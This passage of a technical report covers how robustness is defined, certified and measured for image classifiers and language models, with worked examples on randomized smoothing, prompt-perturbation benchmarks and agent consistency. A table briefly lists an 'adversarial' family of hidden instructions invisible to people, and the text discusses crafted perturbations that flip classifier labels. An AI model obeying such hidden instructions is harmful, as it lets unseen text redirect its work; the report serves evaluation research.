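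Whether stability is worth the loss of accuracy depends on the threat. Brau and colleagues point out that harmful perturbations this small rarely occur by chance. People search for them every day to get past spam filters. For a fracture classifier inside a hospital, the main threat is blurred or badly positioned X-rays, so its developer might reasonably prefer the extra accuracy.

### Proving stability by propagating bounds

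Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer but cannot guarantee that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a standard attack on an image of a handwritten 8. The attack ran for 200 steps, restarted ten times, and found no permitted change that altered the label. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the digit as a 2.

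Such gaps have often led researchers to overrate their own defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, accuracy was often over ten points lower than first reported. It also describes a benchmark that exposed 16 models to nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across all attacks and strengths, the models did worse than random guessing.

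Formal verification proves that no counterexample exists, rather than searching for one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each neuron could take when the input changes by up to ε. It uses the ranges for each layer to calculate those for the next, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the chosen label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the result.

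A toy network whose input is two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.2, shows how stability can be proved. The score for "fracture" is the sum of the two pixels, 0.7, and the score for "no fracture" is the first pixel alone, 0.5. If each pixel may vary by 0.05, the first lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and the second between 0.15 and 0.25. The "fracture" score is then at least 0.60 and the "no fracture" score at most 0.55, so no allowed change can alter the label.

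If each pixel may vary by 0.1, the fracture score could be as low as 0.5 and the other as high as 0.6, so the proof fails even though the label is stable. The fracture score exceeds the other by the value of the second pixel, which never falls below 0.1. The proof fails because the method treats the two scores as independent, as if the first pixel could be dark in one and bright in the other.

Better tools recover some of this lost information. One approach, called branch and bound, divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately. In the toy network, splitting the first pixel's range into three equal parts is enough to complete the proof. Another approach describes each neuron's limits as formulas in the input values, so that the first pixel cancels out. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two and won the 2025 international competition for such software. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues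 (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one brought a 150-point penalty. They still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Proving stability is hard for large networks. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Developers can make the proofs easier by including the bounds in training. Gowal and colleagues did this and proved that a CIFAR-10 network was correct and stable for about 32% of test images under changes of up to 8/255. Networks trained for verification are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests seven-layer networks on small images.

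A cheaper kind of proof limits how sensitive the network can be. If a change of size d in the input can never move the vector of scores by more than L × d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. For Euclidean distance, the label is certain to stay the same within

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Developers can give a whole network a constant of 1 by building it from layers that each have a constant of 1. They then get a certificate for every image it classifies, with almost no extra computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with up to two billion weights. But Brau and colleagues note that attention, the central component of the transformers behind modern language models, has no such constant in its standard form. They know of no transformer with certificates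 as large as those of other image classifiers.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network altogether. Their method, randomized smoothing, treats any existing classifier as a black box and builds a new one from its votes on noisy copies of the image. To certify an image, the software goes through four steps:

1. It makes 100 copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the original classifier on each copy. The most common label becomes the candidate.
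2. It repeats this with 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count it calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of the candidate's true probability under noise. The estimate is too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the candidate with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "fracture", which makes p equal to 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No change with a Euclidean norm below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

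The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, with 90% of it on the fracture side of the classifier's boundary. Altering the image moves the cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share labelled "fracture" falls fastest when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the cloud's movement. A flat boundary with 90% of the cloud on one side must be 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 0.64. More than half of the copies are still labelled "fracture" until the centre crosses that boundary. With any other boundary, the cloud can move at least as far before "fracture" loses its majority.

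A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the version with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% as correct within a radius of 0.5. The version with σ = 1 classified 44% correctly and certified 12% within a radius of 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate.

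Later versions remove the noise with an image-generating model before classifying the copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also adapts the noise level to each image, so one system can perform well at both small and large radii with only slightly more computation than standard smoothing. However, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as still limited to certifying small changes and as lowering ordinary accuracy.

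The table sets results from Bunzel, Hu and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues side by side.

| Method | Images | Permitted change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy within the permitted change | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, leading model | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack failed |
| Adversarial training, leading model | ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack failed |
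| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14, Euclidean | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | 57% | 37% | Proof, with up to a 0.1% chance of error per image |

The CIFAR-10 scores of 81.7% for the Lipschitz network and 75.3% for adversarial training are not directly comparable, because they allow changes of very different sizes. The adversarial training score allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about twelve times the 0.14 that the Lipschitz network's certificates cover. A requirement of "80% certified accuracy" that didn't specify a distance would let the developer choose one small enough to pass.

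Smoothing's guarantees also shrink when converted from the Euclidean norm to the max norm. An ImageNet photograph usually enters the network as about 150,000 values. A Euclidean radius of 0.64, spread evenly over them, allows each value to change by less than half of one brightness step. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes certified radii under the max norm as inherently small.

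### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that a particular classifier gives the same label to a particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it. This is much stronger evidence of stability than a list of failed attacks, because no attack within that distance can change the label. With randomized smoothing, the proof covers only the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that certified the smoothed version and then ran the faster original would have no guarantee.

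The certificate does not prove that the label is right. Brau and colleagues explain that if a classifier confidently misses a fracture, a certificate guarantees only that it will also miss the fracture in every similar image. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the system is in use, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Certified accuracy partly makes up for this by counting only images that are both certified and correctly labeled, but it can be measured only on test images with known answers.

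A certificate also cannot guarantee that real changes will stay within ε. If a different X-ray machine makes every pixel 0.1 brighter, the change is about three times the 8/255 limit, and a small rotation can change some pixels by even more. A developer who wants stability under such changes has to define and test them separately, as AESIA's guide does for rotated images.

Choosing a much larger ε would not solve the problem. Mądry and colleagues observe that anyone allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Even a much smaller ε might allow a change that erases a hairline fracture, and a classifier that kept its label would then be wrong. Choosing the right ε therefore takes medical judgement about which differences matter, and no proof technique can replace that judgement.

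### Why the definition does not carry over to generated text

Text is discrete, so while a pixel can become 0.01 brighter, no word is 0.01 away from "fracture". Letters have no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise or of a small step in the direction that increases the error. A tester can list the possible typing errors instead, but the list grows quickly. A question of 60 letters has 1,500 variants with one wrong letter and more than a million with two. The methods that Cohen and colleagues and others designed for pixels therefore need substantial changes before they can certify a language model's stability.

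Closeness in meaning is also not a simple distance, since "5 mg" is nearer in spelling to "50 mg" than to "five milligrams". A limit on the number of changed characters could therefore require the model to treat 5 mg and 50 mg the same, without covering the rewording to "five milligrams". For images, the norms are a reasonable stand-in for closeness in meaning as long as ε is tiny.

Finally, two differently worded outputs can both be right. The condition f(x′) = f(x) works for labels, but for text it would count any change of wording as instability, even if the two prompts were identical. A definition for generated text has to require instead that the two answers be equally correct, and the person or system judging that can also be wrong.

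## How stability is defined and measured for generated text

A definition of stability for generated text has to compare how often the answers are correct, not how they are worded. Let c(x) be the probability that a system answers the prompt x correctly, and let P(x) be a set of meaning-preserving perturbations of x. The system is stable at x, within a tolerance τ, if

c(x′) ≥ c(x) − τ for every x′ in P(x).

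Suppose the hospital assistant gives the right amlodipine dose in 99% of attempts when the doctor spells the drug correctly, and τ, the allowed drop in accuracy, is one percentage point. The assistant is stable on this question if it is right in at least 98% of attempts under every other wording in the set. This condition resembles local robustness for classifiers, but it uses a list of permitted changes instead of the distance ε, and a tester has to estimate the probabilities by running each prompt many times. The tester also has to choose the list, check that its changes preserve the meaning, and decide which answers count as correct.

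### Which changes count as small

The most direct measure of a change's size is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1.

| Change | Edit distance | Normalised distance | Same meaning? |
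|---|---|---|---|
| "amlodipine" to "amlodipne" | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| "5 mg" to "50 mg" | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| "5 mg" to "five milligrams" | 12 | 0.80 | Yes |

Semantic distance compares meanings instead of spelling. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors a and b, the semantic distance is

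1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine distance between two sentence embeddings is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It is better than measures that compare wording at matching "5 mg" with "five milligrams", but sentences that differ only in a number often have very similar vectors, so it can also miss the difference between 5 mg and 50 mg.

Neither distance gives a safe boundary, so testers usually list particular kinds of change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM Research that applies 68 named transformations in 11 families.

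| Family | What changes |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing; the text comes back as it was |
| Word level | Typing errors, dropped or split words, synonyms |
| Character | Capital letters, look-alike symbols, invisible characters |
| Formatting | Line breaks, tabs, extra spaces, list markers |
| Schema | The order of entries in a description of structured data |
| Normalisation | Abbreviations, date formats, style of quotation marks |
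| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt |
| Context | An added persona or a remark such as "I'm really eager to know" |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording, a change of tone, translation into another language and back |
| Reasoning | Reordered premises, negation |
| Adversarial | Hidden instructions that a person cannot see |

Tran considers a transformation suitable for stability tests if a real user could plausibly produce it and it preserves the meaning. Hidden instructions don't qualify because they change the task. The hospital could further narrow which transformations it tests by looking at what its clinicians type, which probably includes many abbreviations and misspelt drug names but few invisible characters.

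The tool always gives the same result for the same settings, except where a language model does the rewriting. Two laboratories can therefore test different systems with identical typing errors. A requirement that combines several changes has to specify their order, because the order affects the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

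### Who judges that the meaning is the same

A judge's verdict on whether a change preserves meaning depends heavily on the question it is given. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a stability test developed mainly at Meta, counted a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of test and type of change. For the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and deleted words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples per combination. The prompt kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

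Tran used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. The model rated every pair from the formatting, normalisation and padding families as equivalent, but only 74% of the word-level changes. The average was 67% across all the transformations that Tran considers suitable, compared with 15% for those that deliberately change the content. Part of the gap between 67% and 99.8% comes from the stricter question. For example, adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France changes the message but not the correct answer.

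The narrower criterion used by Romanou and colleagues is more useful as a deployment requirement, because a doctor asking about a dose needs the same answer whatever the tone of the question. However, applying it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

Automated judges also make mistakes. Tran's judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. Tran also checked whether the judge was simply approving texts that had barely changed, and found that its verdicts rose with embedding similarity (a rank correlation of 0.57) and fell with edit distance (−0.37). Tran considers the second correlation weak enough to make edit distance an independent check, but it is still moderate.

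Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and both GPT-4o and human annotators judged them. A model may miss the kinds of error it tends to make, so the human labels are better evidence. A hospital could ask two pharmacists to review each altered dose question and discard any they disagree on.

### When two answers count as the same

Edit distance is even less suitable for comparing answers than for comparing prompts. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how much a model's output changed when they corrupted the input. With typing errors in 5% of the input characters, the outputs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had an average normalised distance of 0.51 from its outputs for the uncorrupted input. The text changed a great deal, but edit distance can't show whether it got worse.

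Chan and colleagues found that, on one measure, replacing 30% of the tokens at random changed the output about as much as replacing 30% of the words (0.58 and 0.57). The two differed clearly on a second measure, how well the model predicted the text, and the researchers conclude that a single metric can mislead.

When stability is defined as equal correctness, the tester compares each of the two answers with the reference, not with each other, and records whether it is right. In a multiple-choice test, the tester only has to compare letters. For a dose question, software can extract the number and the unit. For a free-text summary, a person or a language model must check each statement against the patient's record.

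The checker's errors limit what such a test can show. Suppose both answers to every question are right, but the checker wrongly marks 1% of answers as false, at random. About 1% of questions will then appear to change from right to wrong when the wording changes. If the hospital's limit is also 1%, a perfectly stable assistant would come close to failing.

### How much wording changes the score

Romanou and colleagues applied their changes to eight widely used tests. Six were multiple-choice, including MMLU, which covers a broad range of school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The other two asked for computer programs and solutions to school mathematics problems. The changes were of four types:

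- Word manipulation introduces typing errors, splits or merges words, deletes minor words, or adds spaces.
- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Prompt padding puts characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The experiments covered two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompts to the most damaging change, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

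| Model | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

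The largest drop, about 21%, came from padding the prompts of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest Llama model in the group. Tran quotes an earlier figure of 12%, which Romanou and colleagues have since revised. Padding did little harm to the two commercial models. Word manipulation lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, so the larger models had little advantage there.

Paraphrasing was nearly harmless for every model except GPT-5. This result may overstate how well the models handle people's own rewordings, because a language model wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such rewriting may standardise the language and make a question easier to process.

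Each figure in the table comes from the worst of several changes, which can look bad by chance alone. The test conditions also put the commercial models at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and the multiple-choice prompts asked for only the letter of the answer. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models. By late November 2026, the same companies offered GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Romanou and colleagues did not test.

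Several small changes to a prompt can lower accuracy much more than a single change. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B by up to about 45%, and applying the same two changes in reverse order could give a substantially different result. Accuracy generally fell as typing errors increased, while extra spaces and blank lines had irregular and mostly mild effects.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines disturbed the order most. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. A hospital that chose between two assistants using one set of clean prompts might therefore choose differently after adding quotation marks.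 But models with nearly equal scores can also swap places when a tester repeats the same test, so the changes to the prompts do not explain all of the 63%.

Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more stable when Romanou and colleagues gave it prompts with typing errors, deleted minor words or extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average drop caused by the altered prompts shrank from 2.79 to just 2.38 percentage points. The altered prompts also lowered the quality of the reasoning itself, as graded by a language model. These results cover one model and three kinds of change, so they are weak evidence about later models trained to reason at length.

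### Separating hard questions from fragile ones

A model may fail because a question is hard or because of how someone worded it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. They record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, for every question under every wording. The total variance is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

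The brittleness score is the share of the total variation in a model's correctness that reflects changes when the same question is reworded. The rest of the variation reflects how difficult each question is for the model.

Suppose the hospital assistant answers three questions in four wordings each.

| Question | Original | Typing error | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
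| Current amlodipine dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Date of the last blood test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reason for stopping an earlier drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Six of the 12 answers are right, an overall share of 0.5. For results of 0 and 1, the variance is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, so the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The three questions' shares differ from the overall share by 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The average of the squares is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.167, which is the part due to difficulty.
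3. Within the questions, the variances are 1 × 0 = 0, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0 × 1 = 0. Their average is about 0.083, the part due to wording.
4. The brittleness score is 0.083 / 0.25, or 33%.

The brittleness score is a ratio, so it can rise as a system improves. Suppose a better assistant gets 11 of the 12 answers right and fails only on the blood-test question with the typing error. Its total variance is about 0.076, of which 0.0625 comes from wording, so its brittleness score is 82%. This assistant is far more accurate than the first and less sensitive to wording, but its score is much worse. A deployment requirement should therefore limit the amount of variance due to wording, or the share of questions whose answers turn from right to wrong.

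In tests by Romanou and colleagues, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for more than half. They think that many models now have about the same knowledge of these subjects, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing may instead explain the GPQA result, since a model without the knowledge to answer a hard science question can easily switch between options.

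All these shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. They therefore cannot tell whether an answer that changed between two wordings would also have changed between two runs of the same wording.

### Identical prompts with different answers

Even at temperature zero, a language model's answer can change because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions, and their order can vary with the load on the server. Many reasoning models offer no temperature setting.

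A model's average score often changes little between runs. *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for civic information, ran each model three times on the same 410 questions. The gap between a model's best and worst scores averaged 2.2 percentage points. A larger share of the answers may have changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Testing each wording once can make a stable system look unstable. Suppose an AI assistant answers a question about a drug correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the doctor asking misspells the drug's name. If a tester asks once with each spelling, the chance that exactly one answer is right is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and the tester could mistake that difference for an effect of spelling.

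Testers can run the original prompts twice as a simple control for changes that occur even when the input stays the same. The transformation in Tran's catalogue that leaves the prompt unchanged can serve this purpose. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, 30 answers change between right and wrong when the tester repeats the original prompt, and 80 change when the tester adds a typing error. The typing errors then account for roughly 50 of the 80 changes.

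Finding out which questions are fragile takes many more runs. The assistant might answer one question correctly in 9 of 10 attempts with the right spelling and 5 of 10 with the wrong one. Even if spelling had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in seven. With enough runs of every wording, a tester can split the total variance into variance between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording. Only the second measures sensitivity to wording.

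### Getting the answer right every time

Two similar-looking measures summarise repeated attempts in opposite ways. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k are correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 0.9 probability of success on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 66%. Pass@k suits tasks in which software can recognise a correct attempt, such as a computer-checked proof. A doctor who sees one dose on the screen cannot tell whether it came from a good attempt or a bad one, so pass^k is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

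Google DeepMind built a test around the second measure and gave it to 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). It has 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total.

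This family score measures more than stability. Changing the objects in a picture can change the correct answer, so a model may fail because it cannot answer a related question rather than because a harmless rewording changed its answer.

The leading models scored noticeably lower on whole families than on single attempts. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. Astra also had the best family score, 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, had a family score of 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The top five averaged 85.8%, though all five reached 100% on the lenient version of the score, which uses pass@4. With only 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

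Astra's family score was 92.4%, although its accuracy per attempt was only 97.8%. If attempts were independent, that accuracy would give a family score of about 70% (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), and a score of about 92% would require 99.5% accuracy per attempt (0.995^16 ≈ 0.923). The actual score is much higher than 70% because Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families. Astra failed in about 2.2% of attempts and lost 7.6% of families, so in the families it lost, it must have failed in roughly 29% of attempts, or four or five out of 16.

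Errors cluster because every attempt uses the same network and often the same picture. A model that cannot tell two overlapping mugs apart will probably miscount them on the next attempt too, and perhaps in a similar picture. A model that is right 99.5% of the time overall loses almost 8% of the families if its errors fall at random, but at most 2% if it always fails the same 0.5% of questions. The share of families lost therefore has to be measured with repeated runs, because it cannot be worked out from average accuracy alone.

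Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. Faisal reports that mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. This weakness with images could affect an assistant that reads scanned letters or photographs of medicine boxes, though not one that reads typed records.

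The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. Later models should do better on questions chosen this way, partly because some of the original errors were bad luck. This may explain a little of the "significant progress" over six months reported in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer (Rojas 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

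Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models, even though the final set contains only original questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. The published results do not include a human score for whole families, so they do not show whether people are more consistent than the best models.

### Measuring stability in agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps and can go wrong at each one. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested their 15 models on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

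Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of five identical runs in which the agent completes a task. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The researchers deliberately excluded accuracy from the measure, so an agent that never completes a task could meet a requirement based on this measure alone. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

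To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. The score is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9.

Like average accuracy, this ratio can miss changes that cancel out. Tran saw the same effect in language models that answered school science questions. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged. A tester should report how many results changed in each direction as well as the ratio.

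Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the most recent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

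Most agents still performed well when the researchers made a tool fail or changed the format of its data. The models differed much more in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing had little effect on most models, even though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since an agent that slightly misreads an instruction can take many wrong steps, while a model answering a multiple-choice question has only a few options.

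Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score also includes the stability of costs and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, so it does not measure stability alone. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks represent a small part of what agents do. They used one software framework for each set, and another might have given different results. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

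### Whether more capable models will become stable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate tests as models become more capable. They accept that a model that is always right is necessarily consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve. Of two agents with the same imperfect accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks on each run.

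Other results suggest that more capable models are not always more stable. In *SO-Arena* (2026), most of the 18 models kept their answers when testers reordered the answer options, and 14 scored above 0.8 for stability. But the two models with the best overall reliability ranked sixth and eighth in performance. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored below Gemini 4 Neon.

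Still, the objection is stronger for a narrow task than for agents in general. Suppose an assistant is right on 99.9% of attempts at the hospital's dose questions, across all wordings and runs. If a tester picks a question at random and asks it in two randomly chosen wordings, one answer will be right and the other wrong in at most about 0.2% of cases. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees stability on average, but only if it is measured on misspelt and reworded questions too, and that measurement is already a stability test. An assistant that scores 99.9% on correctly spelt questions could still give the wrong dose every time someone types "amlodipne".

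## Methods for making answers more stable

A developer can clean up the prompt before it reaches the model, train the model to treat different wordings of the same request alike, or combine several answers into one. Training requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents a commercial model usually lacks. Such a hospital can change only the input and how it uses the answers.

### Cleaning up the prompt

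A spelling corrector is the simplest protection against misspellings such as "amlodipne". It takes little computation, but a general dictionary may not contain drug names. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports that dictionary-based correction sometimes made a model less accurate than leaving the errors in, and suggests that the corrector replaced specialist words with unrelated ones. A hospital could use its own drug list, but software that changed "hydralyzine" to "hydralazine" without asking the doctor would hide an ambiguity that the doctor should resolve.

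A language model can take context into account when correcting a prompt. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places a correction layer in front of two small models. The layer leaves a prompt alone if it already looks good. Otherwise it uses up to three specialist models, which fix spelling and grammar, rewrite clumsy sentences, or add a few relevant facts. It discards any edit that strays too far from the original or loses a name, number or quotation.

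When the researchers deleted 10% of the words, the smaller model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.7% to 45.8%. The correction layer raised it to 52.8%, and the spelling specialist alone raised it to 51.6%. The layer added about a second and 48 tokens per question. Deleting whole words can remove information that no corrector can restore, so these figures don't show how well the layer handles ordinary misspellings.

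A stronger method is to rewrite every prompt into a standard form. If all wordings of a question become the same prompt, only the model's own randomness can make the answers differ. But the rewrite can change the question. Suppose a patient used to take 10 mg of amlodipine and now takes 5 mg. A doctor asks what dose the patient was on, and the software turns this into a question about the current dose. The assistant will then consistently answer 5 mg, although the doctor was asking about the earlier dose.

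No single wording suits every question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst wording for each question. On average, 54% of that gap depended on the particular question rather than on some wordings being better overall.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested software that adds specialist terms and explicit instructions to vague prompts. The spread of quality scores shrank in all six kinds of task, but the average fell in creative writing and health. For health questions, the average fell from 83.5 to 81.5 out of 100 and the standard deviation from 8.7 to 4.3. A score one standard deviation below the average therefore rose from 74.8 to 77.1, and a hospital might accept a lower average in exchange for that improvement. However, a language model gave the scores, and accuracy counted for only 30% of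 each.

Worked examples in the prompt improve stability less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that including up to five examples generally raised multilingual models' scores, but typing errors still lowered accuracy almost as much as they did without examples. Step-by-step reasoning also helped only slightly when Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5.

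### Training on varied wordings

The text equivalent of adversarial training is to train on several wordings of each question, all with the same correct answer. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different tasks. Mixing the wordings at random worked best for three of the models, raising their scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points over training on a single wording. However, it did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more stable. Each extra wording also lengthens training and helps less than the one before.

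One reason may be that different wordings lead to conflicting changes in the model. For each wording, the training software calculates how to adjust every weight. In the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, and the resulting cancellation reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's alternative discards the smallest adjustments, then, for each weight, finds the direction with the most support and averages only the adjustments in that direction. This roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two smallest models, but reduced accuracy somewhat in one of them. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a less resource-intensive technique that adjusts small added matrices instead of the whole network.

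### Penalising different answers

A consistency loss directly penalises a model for responding differently to two versions of a prompt. For a clean prompt x, a perturbed prompt x′ and a correct answer y, the training software minimises

L(x, y) + L(x′, y) + λ × JS(p, p′).

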